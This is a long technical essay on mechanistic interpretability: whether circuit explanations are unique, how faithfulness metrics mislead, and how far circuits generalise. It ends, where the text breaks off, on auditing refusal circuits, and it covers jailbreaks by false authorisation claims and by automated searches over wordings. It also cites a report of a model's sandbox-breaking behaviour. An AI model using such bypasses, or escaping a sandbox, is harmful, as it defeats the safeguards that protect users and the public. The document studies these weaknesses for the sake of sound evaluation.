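Several rules can fit the outputs a network gives in tests, so researchers look inside the network to try to rule some out. They may want to know which truth table the network computes, including rows nobody has tested, or which algorithm, or series of steps, it uses to compute a truth table they already know. Different algorithms can compute the same truth table. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and a network could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

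Most of the published results are about algorithms. They suggest that internal evidence can rule out many algorithms but seldom leaves only one.

### One swap, before and after training

The simplest example in favour of looking inside a network is the tiny AND network that Geiger and colleagues built. It gave the right answer for every input but failed some swaps of intermediate values until they trained it on one such swap. The table shows how that training changed the network's output on (0,1) when its first intermediate value came from (1,0).

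| | First value | Second value | Weighted sum | Output | AND predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on swaps | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.05 | false | true |
| After one training step | 0.5012 | 0.5512 | 0.13 | true | true |

A positive sum means "true". During training, Geiger and colleagues made this same swap, compared the network's output with AND's prediction, and corrected the weights in the usual way. Testing the four outputs could not have distinguished the two versions of the network.

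The versions differ less than their scores on all 32 swaps (81.25 and 100 per cent) suggest. In four of the original network's six failing swaps, the weighted sum is exactly zero, which counts as "false". If zero counted as "true", the original network would score 93.75 per cent, and its answers on all four rows would stay the same.

There is some evidence that internal structure matters for new inputs too. Geiger and colleagues trained larger networks on swaps, for instance on a task where one handwritten digit in an image points to another. These networks did better on tests of systematic generalisation than networks trained on extra examples or extra tasks. But this shows the benefit of building an algorithm into a network, which is easier than finding one in a network trained in the ordinary way.

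### Searching a whole XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards. They trained a network on XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, which made it small enough to search completely.

In one search, researchers first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off for its activity. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 complete readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

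The other search started from algorithms. They took two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that could represent each formula's intermediate steps, accepting a match only if every swap gave the predicted output. They found matches for both formulas, 159 in total.

For a second network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings, and they list all 24 readings of one circuit. Some of the variety comes from the choice of cut-off. One unit in that circuit counts as NOR (true when neither input is) with a cut-off of 0.321, and as NAND with a cut-off of −0.003. The unit's activity has a high, a middle and a low level, and the gate depends on whether the middle level falls above or below the cut-off. The sigmoid unit that matched either AND or OR was ambiguous for the same reason.

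The rest comes from missing truth-table rows inside the network. Suppose we read one unit as NAND and another as NOR, and want to know which gate the next unit computes from their outputs.

| Network's inputs | NAND | NOR | Next unit as OR | Next unit as a copy of NAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | true | true | true | true |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | true | false | true | true |
| (1,1) | false | false | false | false |
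| none | false | true | true | false |

The readings differ only in the last row, which can't occur because it would need both inputs to be true and neither to be true. Both readings therefore fit, and the list includes them as separate explanations. The same problem arises when a row is missing from training, but here even testing the network on every possible input can't supply the row.

A swap might combine the first unit's activity from (1,1) with the second unit's activity from (0,0). The search that started from algorithms required readings to still hold after such swaps, while the search that started from circuits did not. The search from algorithms was far more selective, and only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed in the second network.

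The four formulas left by the swaps arguably amount to one basic algorithm in this network, setting aside labels and redundant checks. One is "not both, and at least one". Another is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same units, but with high activity in each taken to mean "false" instead of "true". The other two are related in the same way, and each only adds a redundant check that at least one input is true. The swaps were less successful at locating the algorithm, since each of the first two formulas matched two different sets of units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in a network each variable is.

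The counts also depend on the network and its training.

| Change | Readings of circuits | Matches to formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widen from 2 units to 5 | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Training inputs include noise | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | Average stays at about 9.9 |
| Network learns more gates at once, up to four | Fall | Fall |
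| Some training rows are much more common than others | Rise | No clear change |

Training to a lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that matched. Learning several gates had the most encouraging effect, because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare units to support rival explanations. Still, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in the experiment on width had exactly one match to a formula, and none had exactly one reading. The totals for circuits are also too low, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out at least 30 per cent of the network.

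They couldn't search a large network completely, but they searched the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in those layers alone. The problem therefore seems unlikely to be confined to toy networks, though nobody has made a comparable count for a language model.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

In the XOR search, each step of a formula had to match particular units. Researchers usually allow more than this, because networks often spread a variable over many units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function of a layer's activity, we can match a network to every algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

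- We could write the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activity, at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
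- The network already gives the right output on every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random starting weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly meets the second.

A network that computes XOR shows how the proof works. We can label one layer's activity on the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) with the codes (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), respectively. The first number in each code will represent the algorithm's variable, and the second is spare. Either number alone identifies the input, so we can work out the variable's value from the first number, whatever the variable is.

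If we run the network on (0,1) and replace the first number in its code with the first number in the code for (1,0), the code becomes (3,2), which no ordinary run produces. To continue the run, we have to turn this code back into activity. The map can be any one-to-one function, so we can choose which activity (3,2) stands for.

Suppose the algorithm stores the first input and then checks whether it differs from the second. After the swap, the stored value and the second input are both "true", so the algorithm's answer is "false", and we let (3,2) stand for some unused activity that makes the network output "false". Suppose instead that the algorithm stores "at least one input is true" and then rules out the case where both are. After the swap, its answer is "true", so we let (3,2) stand for unused activity that leads to "true". We can assign activity to all 12 mixed codes this way. We never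 run out of unused activity, because the ordinary runs and swaps fit in a list, while the patterns of activity that lead to each output are too numerous for any list.

The same unchanged network now passes every swap test for two different algorithms. It passes because the map is a lookup table of the answers we wanted. This construction resembles the older arguments that even rocks and walls can be mapped onto computations, but it is harder to dismiss because it gets the swaps right as well as the ordinary runs.

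### Aligning untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and measured how many swaps came out as predicted. Their most flexible maps were reversible neural networks.

On the two-pairs task, a trained network was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activity, the three-step circuit matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which suggests that the network makes its comparisons early. With flexible maps, the circuit matched every layer nearly perfectly, which gives no reason to think the comparisons happen early. A flexible map also reached over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

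They then tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the larger ones learned it only after a lot of training. Yet flexible maps gave near-perfect scores for untrained models of every size. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task.

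An algorithm for the two-pairs task that stores the first object unchanged scored near 50 per cent with every kind of map, apparently because even the flexible maps weren't powerful enough. More importantly, scores for the mango task were low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training, because the map had learned what to do with particular names.

### Restricting the map

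The most obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Many researchers already do, because they believe networks represent each variable as a direction in the space of activity. The Pythia results give this some support. In the largest model tested, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored near 100 per cent throughout. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view for this reason, but they admit they can't support the intuition with an argument.

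Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, but other researchers have found language models that seem to represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map could miss a variable like that and lead us to reject the right algorithm. The restriction also wouldn't have helped with XOR, because the maps that Méloux and colleagues used there were already tied to particular units.

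More recently, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They consider a rule that no competent model of English follows: "use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one". Suppose a model's activity includes two numbers, g and n. The number g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for both.

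We can define two new variables, p = g + n and q = g − n. Apart from scale and sign, these are the old axes rotated by 45 degrees. For "man", p is −1.5 and q is −0.5. For "woman", p is 0.5 and q is 1.5. If we run the model on "man" and swap in p from "woman", then n, which equals (p − q)/2, becomes 0.5, and the model writes "are". If we run it on "woman" and swap in p from "man", n becomes −1.5 and the model writes "is". Both results match the absurd rule's predictions. The variable p varies with the subject's gender along one direction and affects the verb along another, although the model never connects gender to the verb. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They give conditions under which linear maps can create one, and stricter conditions for rotations.

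They found such a map for the gender rule in a real model, Pythia-1b. It was slightly more flexible than a rotation, and rotations alone had a weaker effect. Nobody would believe the gender rule, but researchers had taken their other example seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and a plausible hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored carry for 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with the more flexible map.

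But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent. If the model needed that variable to carry, it should have made many more mistakes. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the same information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than ten, and those changes have nothing to do with carrying. The model may well store a carry somewhere, but the successful swaps were poor evidence that the researchers had found it.

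### Other replies and their costs

We could penalize complex maps instead of banning them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a measure that adds the complexity of describing a model's structure to the complexity of interpreting its parts. This would heavily penalize a map that is really a lookup table. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activity, and Sutter and colleagues (2025) say that it was never resolved. Simplicity also does little to separate explanations that are almost equally simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an explanation because it uses one more unit than a completely different one, and report that simplicity couldn't single out an explanation in their experiments.

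Researchers could also require several kinds of evidence for a proposed variable. It could have to pass swaps, work on inputs that weren't used to train the map, and affect the network's accuracy when deleted. They could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and see whether it scores as well. Sutter and colleagues (2026) add a geometric check for parasite features. They vary the activity within the two dimensions that the map uses and record how the output changes. For a genuine variable, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the direction that separates the inputs also changes the output. In the gender and carrying examples, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

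This seems the best of the replies, because each test reveals something the others miss. The names test exposed the flexible maps in Pythia, and deletion cast doubt on the carry variable after the swaps had succeeded. Using several tests takes more work and gives a less definite result. Passing every test means only that nobody has yet found a reason to reject the explanation, and two explanations might both pass.

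Some people would accept that internal evidence may not single out one rule. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and few physicists worry about which is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could be like this if the aim is to predict or control behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise allows more than one alignment map between a network and an algorithm. This attitude is clearly right for the two XOR formulas that differ only in their labels. It is harder to defend when explanations that have fit equally well so far make different predictions about something we haven't tested, because then we have to choose. It also means giving up phrases like "the circuit for this task", which Méloux and colleagues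 found throughout the literature.

### What this means for the truth table

Despite these results, we can still find out what a network does on an input by running it. The XOR networks computed XOR on all four rows, whichever account of their steps is right. The theorem applies only to algorithms that agree with the network on every input in the stated set, so if that set includes (1,0), no map can match a copying network to AND. The untrained Pythia models had near-perfect scores for an algorithm they didn't carry out, but running them without any swaps would show that they fail the task. Running the model without swaps would also rule out the gender rule, since the model writes "is" after "woman".

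The results matter more for rows that nobody has run, because predicting those rows is one of the main reasons to look inside a network. Suppose again that only (1,0) is missing from the training set. If we run the original AND network on (0,0) and swap in its first intermediate value from (1,1), the weighted sum is 0.5 + 0 − 1, or −0.5, and the output is "false". In a copying network with the same layout, the first intermediate value is the first input and determines the answer, so the same swap gives "true". Each output is what the network would give on (1,0), so we can distinguish AND from copying by swapping a value between two familiar inputs, without running the missing row.

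This works because the map was simple and we chose it without using the answers. AND and copying agree on the three training rows. So for a copying network large enough to meet the theorem's assumptions, we could also construct a map that makes every swap give the result expected from AND. The swap that should reveal the copying would then give "false", and we would wrongly expect the network to answer "false" on (1,0).

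Researchers can guard against this by fixing the map before they look at the swaps, or by fitting it on some inputs and testing it on others. In the two-input case they could just run (1,0). But they can't run every input through a large model, and a map that fails when the names in a sentence change is a poor guide to the inputs they haven't run.

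## Whether a circuit found on some inputs holds on others

Researchers usually look for a circuit on a few hundred examples of a task and then call it the network's circuit for that task. Even if no rival explanation fits those examples equally well, the circuit may not describe the network on other examples. A proof doesn't remove this problem, because a certified circuit is guaranteed only for inputs very close to the ones the researchers chose.

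The evidence so far suggests that circuits often hold on some new versions of a task and fail on others. But some apparent failures and successes come from how researchers score a circuit.

### The faithfulness formula

Written as a formula, a circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average score on a dataset, C is the circuit with everything outside it replaced, G is the whole network, and ∅ is the baseline. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit's output favors the right word more strongly than the network's does, and can also be negative.

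The result of testing a circuit depends on the dataset and on what replaces the activity of the parts left out. The final unit computes h − 0.6d, where h is the output of the sigmoid AND unit and d is a signal from elsewhere in the network. Suppose a circuit includes h but leaves out d. We test it only where both inputs are true, so h is 0.9933. For simplicity, we set the baseline to zero.

| Value of d in the test | Replacement for d | Network's average output | Circuit's average output | Faithfulness |
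|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.3933 | 0.9933 | 2.5 |
| Always 1 | Its average, 1 | 0.3933 | 0.3933 | 1 |
| 0 half the time, 1 half the time | Its average, 0.5 | 0.6933 | 0.6933 | 1 |

In the third row, the circuit gets a perfect score because the replacement restores the signal that the circuit lacks. The last row is worse because, with a cut-off at 0.5, the circuit always answers "true" while the network does so only half the time. Faithfulness is still 1 because their average outputs are equal.

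Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that choices like these matter for real circuits too. They took a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small and changed the test used to evaluate it, without changing the circuit itself. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the network's preference for the right name.

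Cutting individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. Replacing activity with activity from another sentence, instead of an average over many sentences, tended to lower it. So did replacing activity at every word instead of only at the words the circuit's discoverers had specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. The median score was well over 100 per cent even under the test that best fits the original hypothesis, which was about particular connections at particular words.

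The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. The original score divided the circuit's average preference by the network's average preference. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages, which gave much higher scores. In the last row of the table, for example, the circuit's output is 70 per cent of the network's when d is 0 and 176 per cent when d is 1, so the average percentage is 123, not 100.

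For a few sentences, the percentages ran into the tens of thousands. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. They found very poor scores even when they looked for a separate circuit for each sentence, and these tended to occur where the whole network's response was close to zero. Dividing by a number near zero makes a small gap look enormous. This explanation seems right for the extremes, but a circuit that gives different answers from the network on half the inputs is still inaccurate.

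The choice of replacement can also change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its makers compiled a program into its weights, so they know exactly how it works. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text of the same length. Replacing that connection's activity with activity from another text of the same length changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, so the connection seems essential. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether we count tracking position as part of the task.

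### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Replacing activity also puts the rest of the network into internal states that ordinary inputs may never produce, so even a test on familiar sentences is, in a sense, a test on unfamiliar inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* examines whether this can make the wrong circuit score higher on faithfulness than the right one.

The paper compares pairs of circuits of the same size, produced by the same automatic method. It measures a circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities are to the network's on 100 prompts. It then scores the circuit's answers on 100 different prompts, for three of the four tasks by how often they match the network's. On these tasks, all in small language models, the more faithful circuit gave worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

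The errors behind these figures were small. When faithfulness favored the worse circuit in a pair, that circuit was worse by only 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points on average, or about one or two prompts out of 100. The two measures should also be expected to disagree sometimes, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer, while a larger change can leave a clear answer the same.

Another weakness of the yardstick is that it too replaces everything outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. The paper acknowledges that a circuit could match the network's answers under that replacement without working the way the network does. The result is good evidence that small differences in faithfulness are unreliable, but weaker evidence that researchers often end up with a bad circuit.

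The losses were much larger when faithfulness was measured by replacing activity with zeros. In one experiment, the researchers randomly edited a published circuit for completing a span of years with a later year. Choosing by faithfulness with zeros selected the worse circuit in 53.4 per cent of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Using activity from other prompts instead reduced these figures to 4.4 per cent and 1.2 points. Part of this difference may arise because the measure used to judge the circuits also replaces activity with activity from other prompts, and so probably favours scores that do the same.

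To test whether the replacements caused the wrong preferences, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact network's signals. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the preference, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, and the restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't compute by itself. But the circuits stayed the same, so the replacements must have contributed to the original preference.

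### Simplified networks and deeper brackets

The replacements are a problem even on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the inputs change as well. They simplified one part of a network, rather than cutting out a circuit, and checked whether the simplified version still behaved like the original.

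They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The network has to predict the type of each closing bracket, so it must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The first layer appears to compute how deeply nested each position is, and the second appears to use that depth to find the matching bracket.

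The original networks made no errors on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. They were almost perfect on new patterns and about 75 per cent accurate on sequences with deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention, which decides which earlier brackets to use. Of the numbers that attention compares, they kept only the few directions along which these varied most over 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified network's predictions matched the original's nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still got nearly all its predictions right, but the simplified network's predictions differed from them considerably. Anyone who studied the simplified network would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalised.

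The errors suggest that the strongest directions recorded coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. That may be enough for simpler sequences but not for ones where several brackets have depths of the same parity. With eight directions, the simplified version still failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Another simplification, by contrast, made the network look better than it was. The original network can spread its attention over many brackets, but Friedman and colleagues moved all of it to whichever bracket had the most. This version matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original at greater depths, which shows that a simplification can pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another.

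They found a similar gap in somewhat larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention component and tested predictions of words that had already appeared in the same function, the simplified network matched the original's correct predictions 75 per cent of the time on Java and as little as 61 per cent on other programming languages. They saw no visible gap on Java code with more deeply nested brackets. This may be because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so the network can predict it without matching brackets precisely.

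### Circuits for variants of one task

The bracket and Java examples come from small networks trained for the purpose. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits in three existing language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made several variants of each of four tasks, 32 variants in total. A variant might have three names instead of two, or ask for a sum in words instead of symbols.

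For each variant, they estimated how much every connection contributed to the answer, averaged this over 600 examples, and kept the top 5 per cent of connections as the circuit. They then scored each circuit on 200 new examples of its own variant and of related ones. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on a related variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than chance variation in the test examples would explain.

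| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling what is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task has the widest gaps. A prompt lists eight objects and their boxes ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H" and so on), then asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on prompts about the first object scored only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, while the circuit found on prompts about the eighth scored 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on first-object prompts, but its full results give 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on first-object prompts.

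Encouragingly, in 129 of the table's 136 pairs, at least one of the two circuits worked for both variants. Which variant researchers start with can matter a great deal. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on sentences with two names scored 0.57 on sentences with three, while the three-name circuit scored 0.98 on both. Harder examples may therefore sometimes give a more general circuit.

The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence that a network handles two variants differently, but they are not equally convincing. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, yet Rai and colleagues count higher scores as better even above 1. In one pair, a circuit scoring 0.96 failed because the other variant's own circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to a perfect match. Other failures are much clearer. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on sentences with ordinary names scored 0.56 when "Person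 X" and "Person Y" replaced the names, while the new variant's own circuit scored 0.83. In the reverse direction, the scores were 0.60 and 0.73.

The overlap between two circuits' connections is only a limited guide to whether the circuits transfer. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits from separate halves of one variant's data had an overlap of only 0.58, so much of the difference between circuits comes from the choice of examples. They also warn that a lower score can reflect a harder variant instead of a different mechanism. GPT-2 small, for example, was right on only 61 per cent of the sentences with three names.

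Wu and colleagues found a sharper division when they looked for a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, when they applied a circuit from one sentence to another, it encouraged singular verbs when it should have encouraged plural ones.

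They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the same task in endless ways. This goes a little further than the evidence, since one mechanism could handle many phrasings, and the circuits for continuing a sequence transferred in every pair that Rai and colleagues tested. But their conclusion does suggest that anyone reporting a circuit should list the phrasings on which it has been tested, much as the view that ties implementation to stated inputs would require.

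### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues show that looking for a circuit on a wide mixture of examples, which researchers might do to avoid these failures, can hide a difference instead of removing it. They mixed addition problems and box prompts in equal numbers and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
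| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. It seems to be mostly the two single-task circuits put together.

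The method averages each connection's contribution over all the examples, so a connection that matters a lot for only half of them can still rank in the top 5 per cent. High faithfulness on a varied dataset therefore doesn't show that the network uses the same mechanism on all the examples.

The mixture doesn't always turn out this way. With a cruder method of estimating contributions, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. For another pair of tasks, the circuits from the cruder method already worked partly on each other's task, so there was little to mix.

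Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them, then looking for a circuit in each group. This separated different tasks cleanly but was less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in four cases, while random groups showed a boundary between variants in two.

### Predicting errors from internal activity

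An incomplete description of a network can still help predict when it will go wrong. In the bracket networks, for example, we should expect the right closing bracket when the second layer gives the most attention to the correct opening bracket, and a mistake otherwise. Friedman and colleagues report that where this attention goes is highly predictive of success in most cases.

It becomes less reliable at greater depths, where the network sometimes gives the most attention to the correct bracket and still makes the wrong prediction, because too much attention goes to other brackets. Suppose the correct bracket is round and gets 40 per cent of the attention, while three square brackets get 20 per cent each. The square brackets have 60 per cent between them, so the network may well predict a square bracket. This also explains why the version with all its attention on one bracket did better than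 the original on deep sequences.

The total attention on each type of bracket would probably be a better warning sign than the single highest value. But we would know to look at it only after seeing the highest value fail on deeper sequences. As with tolerance bands and alignment maps, choosing the sign before testing it is safer. Researchers should also compare it with signs that are easier to measure, such as the depth of a sequence or the network's confidence. If those predict errors just as well, the internal sign adds little.

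### A new mechanism or an incomplete description

When a circuit fails on new inputs, the network may be using different parts, or the circuit may have been incomplete from the start. The network's weights are the same for every input, so in one sense its mechanism never changes, but a part that does nothing on familiar inputs can become important on others.

The unit that computes h − 0.6d is an example of this if d is always 0 on familiar inputs. A circuit without d then fully explains how the network produces its answers on those inputs, and it fails only when d becomes 1. For the bracket networks, the description was more likely incomplete. The networks probably tracked exact depth on familiar sequences too, and the simplified version lost that information with little effect on its predictions there.

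The two failures need different remedies. If the circuit was incomplete, a more careful search on the same inputs might find the missing parts. If the network relies on different parts for the new inputs, researchers need examples of those inputs to find them.

One way to distinguish them is to first find a second circuit on the new inputs, using the same method and the same circuit size. If the second circuit also fails there, the method may be the problem. If it succeeds, researchers can test the connections that appear only in the second circuit by running the network on the familiar inputs and replacing those connections' activity with activity from other familiar inputs. They should measure the change in the network's graded output as well as its answers, because a part can have a small effect without changing an answer.

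If the output changes, those connections were already contributing and the first circuit was incomplete. If the output stays the same on familiar inputs but changes when researchers make the equivalent swap on new inputs, the network is using parts that it didn't use before. In the example with d, swapping one familiar value for another replaces 0 with 0, so the output stays the same, correctly indicating a new part. Testing the first circuit's connections on the new inputs would also help. If replacing them no longer changes the output, the network has probably stopped using that mechanism.

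Rai and colleagues did part of this test when they found a separate circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. For the box prompts, the circuit for the eighth object also worked on prompts about the first, so the first object's circuit may have left out parts that the network uses for both. But Rai and colleagues point out that the network could also have two partly overlapping mechanisms. Testing the extra connections on prompts about the first object would help decide between these explanations.

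Replacing one part of a network can still mislead us if the network has a backup route, because the output may stay the same even though the network normally uses that part. Researchers can check for this by replacing both routes together. The result may also depend on the kind of replacement, as it did for the circuit that Miller and colleagues tested. For example, forcing d to 1 on a familiar input would change the output, although no familiar input sets d to 1. The change would be a useful warning that the network is sensitive to d, but it would not show that d has any role in the network's ordinary answers on familiar inputs.

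## What circuit-level claims about safety-relevant behaviour can support

Suppose an AI developer tells an auditor, "This circuit makes the model refuse when a request is harmful and not authorised." The auditor wants to know how the model will treat millions of future requests, but has only the circuit and a few thousand tests as evidence.

### The truth table for refusal

A request might be authorised because it comes from a security company that the developer has vetted. We assume the developer's system marks these requests for the model with a signal that users can't fake. Users can also type that they are authorised, whether or not it is true. To keep the table short, we assume that everyone who is authorised says so.

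| Harmful | Authorised | User claims authorisation | Intended rule | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | answer | answer |
| no | no | yes | answer | answer |
| no | yes | yes | answer | answer |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | refuse | answer |
| yes | yes | yes | answer | answer |

The proxy is "refuse if the request is harmful and the user doesn't claim to be authorised". It goes wrong only on harmful requests with a false claim. Testers who collect ordinary harmful and harmless requests may include very few of these, and a mistake on one gives dangerous help to somebody who lied to get it. (Another proxy, "refuse every harmful request", goes wrong only when the user really is authorised. That mistake makes the model less useful but is usually less dangerous.)

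Without the signal, no circuit could follow the intended rule from the conversation alone, because true and false claims can be worded identically. Developers can also handle authorisation outside the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. The widely available Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. In such an arrangement, the whole system carries out the rule, so a circuit in the shared model implements at most part of it.

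### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose the auditor tests the model on 3,000 independent requests, drawn at random from the kind it gets in use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million similar uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

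A model that always follows the proxy could easily pass 3,000 random tests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and comes with a false claim, there is a 74 per cent chance that the tests include no such request. The model would still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

Testing that row separately is much more efficient. If the auditor tested 3,000 harmful requests with false claims and found no failures, the upper bound on that row's failure rate would be 0.1 per cent. A million uses would include about 100 such requests, so we would expect at most 0.1 failures from them. If the auditor runs 3,000 tests on each of the six rows and wants 95 per cent confidence in all six bounds at once, each bound rises to about 0.16 per cent.

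The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 requests are 30 templates with 100 small variations each, the model may succeed or fail on a whole template at a time. In the worst case, the 3,000 requests are no better than 30 tests, and the bound is almost 10 per cent.

These bounds do not apply when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose one wording in 2,000 gets past the model. Then 3,000 random tests have a 22 per cent chance of missing all such wordings, but an attacker whose program tries 10,000 wordings has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding one. The attacker can then reuse it as often as they like.

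This is why a claim about the circuit is attractive. If researchers could prove that a typed claim never affects the decision to refuse, the model would have to treat a harmful request the same way with or without a false claim. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than any number of random tests. But nobody has proved anything like this for a large language model, and the certified circuits described earlier come from much smaller networks.

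### Refusal circuits in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a "replacement model", which approximates part of the network with 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to the answer and drew the result as an attribution graph. They then tested the graph by changing those features' activity in the original model.

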